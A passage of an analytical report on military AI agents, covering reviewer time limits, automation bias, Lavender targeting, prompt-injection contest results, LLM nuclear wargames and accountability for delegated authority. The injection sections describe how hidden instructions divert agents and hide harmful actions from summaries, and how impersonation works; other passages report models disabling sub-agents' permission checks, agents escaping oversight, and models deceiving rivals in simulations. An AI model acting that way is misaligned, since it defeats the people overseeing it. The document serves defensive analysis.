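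The analysts accepted the agent's alarms less readily. When it wrongly called a harmless email dangerous, 54 percent of those who saw its verdict also called the email dangerous, as did 48 percent of those who judged it without the agent. Chance could explain that difference. The paper labels its times as seconds, but they add up only if they are minutes, at about two per email. These analysts therefore had longer than the 90 seconds in the depot example, and they still missed nearly half of the threats that the agent had cleared.

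Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, and he concludes that analysts should skip the emails it clears because they rarely correct those decisions. Under that arrangement, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many dangerous emails per minute. This may suit an office, but it is riskier for a unit under attack because an intruder would try hard to look like something the agent clears.

A reviewer can also fail without being tired or rushed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The paper reports that people who approved every action themselves let through about 40 percent of those seven. Another group could write standing rules in advance, but mostly chose "ask", and let through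 about 60 percent. Eighteen requests are too few to tire anyone, so some reviewers did not see that an action was out of bounds. Soldiers, however, know their work better than these participants knew the agent's.

Reviewers may also grow more lenient over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent of their earliest reviews to 42.4 percent of their latest, while comments on the code fell by 22 percent. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell. The agents improved during 2025, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. The rise in approvals and drop in comments together suggest weaker scrutiny but don't prove that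 more bad code got through.

Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). People who get too many prompts may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that an agent that refers 500 actions a day to one person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the person will be approving by reflex when the dangerous one arrives.

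Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities needed to do it. An agent produces plans, reasons and records of its actions faster than a person can read them. The person also does less of the work, and so loses the skill and understanding of the situation needed to notice errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues rely on other people's studies, many of them about programming, writing and office work, so any estimate of how fast a soldier's judgment would decline is a guess.

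None of this isolates the effect of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, came closer by putting some AI-assisted assessments under time pressure. Participants did not accept wrong advice more often when hurried, but they relied on it more heavily, and their accuracy fell further than the time limit alone would explain. If the same is true in a command post, reducing a review from 90 seconds to 20 might make mistakes worse without making them much more frequent.

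### The Patriot shootings

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war, a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 that April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the system's automated tracking and its means of telling friend from foe both went wrong, and the organisation habitually relied on the automated settings.

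In the Tornado's case, the software misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Having a minute rather than 20 seconds was of little use to a crew trained to believe the label on the screen.

Fifteen years earlier, an American crew had made the opposite mistake. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification, according to Kahn and colleagues. A rule telling crews to trust the machine less would have made the later disaster less likely but this one more likely. Crews need a way to find out whether the machine is right, and they can seldom do that in a few seconds.

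### Machine-generated targets in Gaza

In principle, reviewers in Gaza had more time than a Patriot crew. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises the reporting, including an internal assessment that roughly one identification in ten was wrong. Nobody has independently audited that error rate, but if it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

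TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes an officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did "dozens of them every day" and had "zero added-value as a human". According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the 20 seconds were usually spent making sure the target was male. That check could catch a woman whom the system had marked, but not a man it had marked wrongly.

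The Israeli army disputed this account. In June 2024 it described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that a person's presence in it did not make an attack lawful. The army said its data tools do not generate strike orders. Analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the legal definitions, it said, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. It said an authorised officer must also approve targets suggested by Habsora, a related system for buildings and other objects. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early claim that operators had only seconds per strike was probably incorrect, and that the results reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required.

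The army described what its rules require, and the officers described what they did in the first weeks, so both accounts could be partly true. It is unclear from public evidence how common the 20-second check was, but a shortage of time would not have forced anyone to check that quickly. Spending 90 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take 925 hours, or about 12 eight-hour days for ten analysts. An officer who did 60 checks a day at 20 seconds each spent 20 minutes on them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists automation bias, pressure to produce many targets, and fatigue as other likely causes of hurried review. Commanders could have ordered longer checks and accepted fewer targets.

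The explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer raises a different problem. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who published a study of Lavender in June 2026, say in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that Lavender gave everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and that the army could set the threshold above which a person became a target. If so, an officer could add thousands of names in one decision by lowering the threshold a few points. A reviewer who then checked one name, whether for 20 seconds or 20 minutes, would be examining only a small part of that decision's effect.

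### When the agent acts unless somebody objects

A slow review does the most damage when the agent does not have to wait for it. Suppose the depots' agent still proposes 120 actions an hour, but announces each one and carries it out after two minutes unless somebody objects. One reviewer who takes 90 seconds per action can examine 40 an hour, so the agent carries out the other 80 unexamined, although a person is nominally on the loop for all 120.

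In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies how to govern autonomous systems, calls this an authority vacuum, in which the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". Oktenli also warns that a reviewer who checks actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence, and a reviewer with 20 seconds per item has little chance of noticing such a sequence.

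Oktenli proposes reversing the default for grave actions, so that a mechanism outside the AI model would hold the action for a fixed period and cancel it if nobody approved in time. This is clearly right for a strike on a building, since the force can usually strike later. In a network attack, however, cancelling by default would leave up to 80 infected machines an hour connected. Oktenli therefore wants the agent's authority to depend on what the action affects. An agent could collect more sensor data on its own but would need a person's explicit approval for a strike near civilian infrastructure.

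If proposals are cancelled by default and 80 lapse every hour, the officers who wanted those actions will complain, and the easiest way for a reviewer to stop the complaints is to approve faster. The command could then end up with the 20-second review it was trying to avoid. When many proposals lapse, the command should add reviewers or slow the agent, rather than blame the reviewer.

### The argument from speed

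In some situations no staffing plan leaves time for approval. Suppose ten missiles come over the horizon 30 kilometres from a warship, flying at 300 metres a second. They arrive in 100 seconds. An officer who needs 90 seconds per decision can approve one interception, and one who needs 20 can approve five. The ship survives only if somebody has already switched its defences to automatic. The Pentagon therefore exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior review when they fire only at equipment.

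Oktenli wants enforceable limits but rejects slowing autonomy to human speed, because an opponent who did not slow down would gain the advantage. This argument is sound for missile defence and much of network defence, but weaker for planned strikes. A headquarters or a bridge on a target list will still be there in ten minutes, so a person can spend that time checking it with little loss. Moving targets fall in between.

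Reviewers may be worse at planning than the agent whose plans they review. According to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley 2026), the best AI tool in DASH-3 in September 2025 produced battle plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain, working without AI, took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

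The comparison favoured the tool. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems, unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and a stressful hour in which to work, while the company behind the best tool had carefully prepared the data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use. But war is also unfamiliar and stressful, and if a staff gets half its own plans wrong under such conditions, a commander should not assume that the same staff will improve a machine's plans by overruling them. Overruling can also do harm, as the cadets showed when they ignored good advice 229 times.

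Faster targeting also leaves fewer people to check the work. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Presumably some of those 2,000 people caught one another's errors in the course of their work. A force that relies on 20 people gains a great deal of speed, but it has to replace those incidental checks with deliberate ones.

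### Making reviewers better

Training seems to help, though the evidence is thin. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in training. Civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets were right to give the tested adviser more weight, but part of their difference from civilians may come from who applies to West Point and who gets in. Their training also had no visible effect on the habit of rejecting good advice.

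The design of the reviewer's job can also change results. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when an AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide those cases alone and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. For the depots, this might mean that the agent cuts off obviously infected workstations without review, and the sergeant gets 20 difficult cases an hour instead of 120 mixed ones. Spending ninety seconds on each would then take half an hour. The arrangement depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy, because the sergeant would not review cases where the agent was confident but wrong.

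Another approach is to save reviewers time by gathering the evidence for them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who worked inside a security operations centre, an office that watches networks for attacks, and noticed that analysts spent much of their time fetching evidence from one system after another. They built an assistant that gathered the evidence and drafted a report but left the decision to the analyst. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study. If a reviewer spends 70 of 90 seconds opening logs, such a tool could make a 20-second review nearly as good as a 90-second one. Davidovic's objection still applies, because the assistant selects the evidence the analyst sees.

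Other proposals are meant to keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest pauses in the interface, rotation between tasks, and practice at doing the work by hand. Yu and colleagues would have a second person check long runs of approvals by one reviewer. Annett and Giordano, in the second part of their essay, call passive monitoring insufficient and want mandatory checkpoints once an operation crosses set thresholds. These ideas are reasonable, but the proposals don't include trials on military reviewers, and each would take time from people who are already short of it.

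### What to measure

A command could test how well its own reviewers judge an agent's proposals in the time they have. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known-bad outputs among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long approvals wait in the queue.

For the depots, planting one error in every 50 proposals would put about 19 in front of a reviewer in an eight-hour shift and nearly 100 in a working week. A week's total is enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The software would have to prevent planted proposals from taking effect if a reviewer approved them. The command could then compare reviews of 20, 45 and 90 seconds, at the start and end of a shift, and count the sound proposals that reviewers blocked as well as the bad ones they caught. It should also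 run the same cases with the agent alone and with people alone, since review adds nothing if the agent and reviewer together do no better than either alone. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they know about, so the test would probably overstate how well reviewers perform.

Kahn and colleagues describe their work with cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but it used only ten pictures of aircraft. Data from officers reviewing a real agent's proposals under realistic pressure would do more than further argument to settle whether 20 seconds is enough for a real review.

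The tests would also show how much reviewer time it takes to prevent each mistake. Suppose reviewers see 120 proposals an hour, 12 of them bad, and catch a quarter of the bad ones when they spend 20 seconds on each proposal and three-quarters when they spend 90. The longer review would add 140 minutes of work an hour and stop six more bad actions, or about 23 minutes for each mistake prevented. That is worth spending to prevent a strike on the wrong building, but not to prevent a workstation from being wrongly isolated.

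## Whether an agent stays within its limits when an opponent interferes

When a military command tests reviewers by planting errors in their queues, it uses only errors its testers thought of, whereas an opponent chooses what kind of error to plant, and where and when.

Suppose that in an ordinary year the depot's agent wrongly disconnects about one workstation a month. The colonel can accept this because the errors are random and mostly affect laptops that nobody needs that night. An intruder who learns what triggers the error can cause ten in one night, on the machines that schedule the fuel convoy, an hour before it leaves, even though the agent and the authority it was granted have not changed. The peacetime error rate measures how often the agent errs by chance, so it is a poor guide to how often an opponent can cause errors deliberately.

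An opponent can feed the agent false data so that a healthy workstation looks infected. The agent stays within its permissions when it disconnects that workstation, because the gateway checks only whether it may disconnect workstations and cannot tell whether this one is infected. The opponent can also impersonate a superior, for example with a message that seems to come from the colonel and permits the agent to touch the servers. Or he can use real infections to exhaust the agent's nightly allowance of disconnections. If he infects ten unimportant laptops, the agent correctly disconnects them all and then cannot disconnect an important one that he infects later that night.

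A cap of ten disconnections a night limits the damage from bad luck in peacetime, but an opponent could use the colonel's own agent to do damage up to that cap. She should therefore set it at the number of disconnections the depot could withstand on the worst possible night.

### How often planted instructions work

Most agents read material that outsiders can write, such as emails, web pages and incident reports. A language model receives this material and its orders as the same kind of text, so an instruction hidden in the material can divert it from its orders. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

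In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a large contest with the UK's AI Security Institute to test how well AI agents resist attackers. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to push 22 models into 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 62,000 attempts (about 3 percent) succeeded. The news site The Decoder reports an average success rate of 12.7 percent, which presumably counts only some of the attempts, and says that every agent failed at least once in every category. The contest paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports success rates near 100 percent across models and scenarios, presumably for attackers who could keep trying.

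A second contest focused on planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an email-sorting agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its summary. All 13 models failed at least once, and attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to fool.

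The hidden failures matter for any command that relies on review, because a sergeant who reads only the agent's summary would see nothing wrong, however much time she had.

Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. A stranger would know much less, but a foreign intelligence service could learn some of this over months. It could also respond to what the agent did, which the contest did not allow.

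Even a low success rate per attempt can give an attacker a good chance over many attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 attempts, an attacker has a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once if *p* is 0.5 percent, and is almost certain to succeed if *p* is 8.5 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and defenders may notice a run of them. In the contest, though, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so the attackers had not run out of ideas.

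Newer tests therefore often measure the share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts. On one Gray Swan test, that share fell from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On Gray Swan's public tracker, the best models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, score 2.3 and 2.5 percent, and the worst, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, scores 94.3 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

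The best models are improving. But if an opponent made 15 attempts on each of 400 depots and the 2.3 percent rate held there, he would still succeed at about nine. Because models differ so much, choosing one is also among the most important security decisions a command makes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. That is awkward for armed forces, because they can run and modify open-weight models without being subject to a supplier's veto.

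Attackers are improving as well. OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to find these weaknesses. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). After practising in a simulation, it also got a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of one item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI uses these attacks to train its own models, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. That is a large gain, but a hostile state could build a different attacker, which the model had not trained against, and hold it back until a war.

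Cisco tested how 15 commercial models respond when an attacker adapts over several exchanges. Testers typed their requests directly to the models, so the results do not measure how models handle instructions planted in material they read. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed a few percent of single requests and nearly 25 percent of the longer attacks. Anthropic's models went from a few percent to between 11 and 16 percent. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88 percent of the longer attacks with reasoning off and roughly half as many with it on. A military command that turns reasoning off for faster answers may therefore make its agent easier to manipulate.

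Impersonation exploits a slightly different weakness, which is that an agent may accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on those models, notes that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at resisting such claims. Capability tokens largely solve this problem, because an impersonator's message does not carry the colonel's digital signature and the gateway ignores it. The opponent then has to steal her key or deceive her. The review also mentions that, in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases, the model started sub-agents with their permission checks disabled. The gateway therefore has to check every agent's requests to use tools, including requests from agents the colonel does not know about.

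### Language models in simulated crises

An opponent who cannot insert text into an agent's input can still shape the situation the agent responds to, for example by bluffing or issuing an ultimatum. Researchers have studied this by having language models advise or play national leaders in fictional crises.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries and found that most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. A few games ended in nuclear use. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive and were sensitive to how the scenario was set up. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

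In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, for 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents. The table shows how often each model crossed each of three thresholds in the 14 times it played a leader, counting a match against its own copy as two.

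| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options that meant conceding something, even when losing.

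These percentages are a poor forecast of what a model would recommend to a real government, because the games had winners and losers, the models played rival superpowers, and no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. The effect of deadlines is more informative. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that he could not completely isolate the effect of deadlines, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. If a deadline does change a model's behaviour that much, an opponent can cause that change by announcing one.

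The models also misled one another. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike on the 19th. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack for that turn, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out. An opponent can mislead a human staff with a false reputation too, but a staff officer might have asked why the other side would keep holding back as defeat approached.

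*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by two experts. Half of the scenarios were about escalation. Each model answered each version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of the escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended a nuclear threat much more often, and the combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model.

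A single multiple-choice question gives a model fewer chances to escalate than a long contest, which may explain much of the difference from Payne's results. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and some models proposed a course of action that wasn't on the list when allowed to.

The consistency results matter more for a commander who might rely on such advice. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Three models gave nuclear answers more often, by four to eight percentage points, when the prompt also said that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Anyone who influences the wording of a crisis report can therefore shift the advice slightly, though repeating the same question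 can also change it from a non-nuclear option to a nuclear one.

A staff could ask a model the same question 20 times and show the commander all the answers. That would show how much the answers vary but would not remove a consistent bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Whose network the agent acts on

Armed forces are closest to letting agents act alone against a live opponent in cyber defence. Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber arm, said in August that AI lets attackers do in minutes and seconds what used to take months, and that defences must move as fast, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*.

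The Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read its network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes an Army official who feared that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would give opponents something new to attack. Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency, wants agents to make some decisions on the fly, but he worries that an adversary could hijack or poison them. In MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine Defense Work*, he describes a gradual approach in which people would first approve each response rule that an AI writes and later let some take effect immediately.

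The Army owns its network, so it can disconnect one of its laptops without anyone else's permission, and the commanders responsible for each part of the network can delegate that decision. It is unclear how much they want to delegate to AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes Eubank asking in October, "Are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" If an opponent fools such an agent, most of the harm falls on the Army itself.

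Striking back at a computer outside the network requires a different authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine on cyberspace operations separates defensive measures inside a military network from response actions, which affect other people's systems without their permission. Response actions need a specific, coordinated military order. By statute, the Secretary of Defense may conduct cyber operations when properly authorised, and in 2018 a classified presidential order reportedly let the president delegate more of these decisions to the Secretary. The colonel at the depot has none of this authority, so she cannot grant it to her agent, just as an agent cannot give a sub-agent a permission it lacks.

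The public rules do not settle whether someone higher up could give such authority to a program in advance. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, and its method would fit them badly anyway. Under the directive, officials approve a weapon for stated uses, but the same software may do routine maintenance on the Army's network and commit a hostile act on a foreign one. Officials would therefore have to approve where the software may act and what effects it may have, as well as its design.

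*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme for AI agents that would work on other people's systems. Documents for possible contractors call for agents that can "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise the targets they identify. The programme is at an early stage, and these documents do not establish who would approve each attack. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such a mandate to autonomous systems is "incredibly dangerous" and pointed out that AI systems have already attacked unintended targets. Lawrence likewise mentions agents from leading AI companies that escaped oversight and hacked other organisations.

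An opponent could arrange such an error. Attackers commonly work through other people's computers. Suppose an intrusion at the depot appears to come from a hospital's server in an allied country. If the agent strikes back automatically, it disables a hospital that the opponent chose as the victim. Reid and colleagues note that in open environments, which have no central authority, controls move beyond the reach of the organisation that deploys the agent. The sergeant could stop the agent but could not restore the hospital's records.

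Speed is a weaker reason for automatic action abroad than inside an army's own network. The depot's agent can block traffic from the hospital's server at its own network's border within seconds, which stops that line of attack without damaging anything abroad. Some floods of traffic are too large to block this way, and commanders might approve a few responses in advance, against computers that analysts have already identified. Otherwise, an army could let agents act automatically inside its network but require a person's order for anything outside it.

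### Incidents that an opponent wants

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, raised a broader form of this worry in a letter to Hegseth on June 12, a week after NSPM-11 ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. He argued that a hasty revision would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Such an incident could lead a host government to restrict American access, bases or overflight, which gives adversaries a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing one.

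Suppose the coastal drone flies from an ally's airfield, and an opponent makes a fishing boat look like a missile launcher to the drone's sensors. The drone sinks the boat, and videos of the wreck spread widely by evening. The ally's parliament may then vote to close the airfield, even though the opponent has not damaged any American aircraft.

Gallego's letter cites no case in which this has happened, and accidents do not always have such an effect. Britain kept fighting alongside the United States after the Patriot battery shot down its Tornado in 2003. But after American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at border posts in 2011, Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan for about seven months and made the Americans leave an air base. Relations were already bad, partly because of the raid that killed Osama bin Laden that May. An opponent can choose the country in which to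 provoke an incident, and the incident would probably do the most damage where people already resented the American presence.

Autonomy also makes it harder to repair the damage. Investigators can question the pilot after an ordinary accident, but after the drone sinks the boat, the Pentagon might have to persuade the ally that somebody tricked the machine. To prove it, officials would have to reveal what the sensors recorded and how the software recognises a launcher, which would help the next person who wanted to trick it. Without that evidence, the ally would have little reason to believe them, even if they were telling the truth.

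Gallego asked the Pentagon to say by June 26 whether it had assessed this risk and whether it regularly briefs allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. Such briefings would be an easy precaution, because a government that had agreed in advance to a weapon's limits would be less shocked by an accident. They would also be a change for the department, which has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

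### Testing, guards and people

People who favour giving agents more authority can reply that armies should test them against opponents who adapt. The fall in attackers' success rates suggests that this works, at least against known kinds of attack, but good results become outdated. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the second contest, calls security testing a "continuously moving target" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers easily got past defences with no reported failures. The Army plans automated exercises to test its cyber defences, according to The Vanguard USA, but its principal cyber adviser gave no date for the solicitation.

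Software guards around the model also help. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 by itself 3.7 percent of the time. They succeeded in none of 129 scenarios once the company added one layer of software that scanned incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocked dangerous actions. The second layer does much the same job as the gateway at the depot, and it works even when the model follows a hidden instruction. An army could go further by splitting the work between two agents. One would read outside emails but have no tools, and the other would disconnect machines but see only data from the army's own sensors. An opponent could still tamper with the sensors, but that is harder than sending an email. The second agent would also miss a genuine warning sent by email until a person passed it on.

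Human staff fall for deception too. The German commanders in Sicily who counterattacked where there was no enemy were experienced officers, and Bono's security analysts missed some dangerous emails even without an agent to mislead them. A fair comparison would need to test soldiers and agents doing the same job against the same deception, and there seems to be no public test that does this. Agents have some advantages in principle. Nobody can bribe them or threaten their families, and once engineers find a weakness they can correct it at every depot within days, while retraining 400 sergeants could take months.

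But if every depot runs the same model with the same settings, they could all make the same mistake at once, which 400 sergeants would not. The average of nine successful attacks could then mean none for months and several hundred in one night. Some attacks in the second contest worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Buying different models for different depots would help somewhat, although CAISI found that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones.

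For the most dangerous actions, a person and an agent together may be harder to fool than either alone. Text that misleads a language model will often look strange to a sergeant, and a caller who misleads a tired sergeant does not change what the agent's sensors detect. An opponent would need one story that deceived both. This protection works only if the sergeant can see the original evidence, because an agent under the opponent's control could write her a summary that looks normal.

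## Who answers for harm done by an agent with delegated authority

An opponent can still cause harm by deceiving both the agent and the sergeant. Suppose the two of them are tricked into cutting off the laptop that schedules the fuel convoy, and a unit at the front runs out of fuel. Army rules make the colonel accountable because she delegated the authority. But she was asleep at the time and had set sensible limits, so it may be unfair to punish her. Some philosophers think it would be unfair to blame anybody for harm done by certain machines.

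### How the gap arises

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has five steps:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The maker describes the machine's behaviour in a manual, so an operator can predict the results and answers for them. If the machine behaves differently, the maker answers.
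3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine as it runs, because it is faster or better informed than they are.
5. Societies will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

For some harms, there will be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own behaviour since leaving the factory.

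The third step fits AI agents only partly. A language model usually stays fixed between releases, although an agent's memory grows and Army Cyber Command retrains its agents. The first step is more doubtful, because we often blame people who could not have predicted the particular harm. A driver who parks on a hill with bad brakes doesn't know whose fence the car will hit. The colonel can't say which laptop her agent will wrongly disconnect, but she can know that it will disconnect some. We don't need a guarantee against errors to judge whether a risk was reasonable, although Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge like hers because it provides no such guarantee.

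The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the just war rule that someone must be able to answer for each death. He argues that killing people without meeting this rule treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for war crimes.

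Sparrow considers who should be put on trial instead. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the buyer took on that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, blaming the programmers for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is a good reason to hold the officer responsible when a weapon is merely imprecise. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's order only influences the choice, and punishing the officer becomes less fair the more freely the machine chooses.

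Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be punished, because punishment has to make its object suffer in a way that would leave us owing it an apology if it proved innocent. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but cannot bear full moral responsibility, and whose commanders do not really control them. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

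Sparrow considered the weapons of 2007 still comparable to other long-range weapons, so his argument against holding the commander responsible concerns more independent machines. His shorter passage about operators applies now. It describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. The officer who approves a ranked list of buildings is in the same position. She is free to refuse but may not know the facts, and Matthias's test for responsibility requires both freedom and knowledge.

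### Accepting the risk, sharing the blame, or living with the gap

The most common answer is that whoever deploys a system accepts its risks, including those she can't predict in detail. Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon as though it were a dumb one. That is less of a problem than he suggests, because a commander can find out roughly how often an agent errs and decide whether the task is worth the risk. But this answer holds only if she had that information. If the supplier's tests showed that the agent confuses clinics with barracks and nobody told her, she didn't accept that risk.

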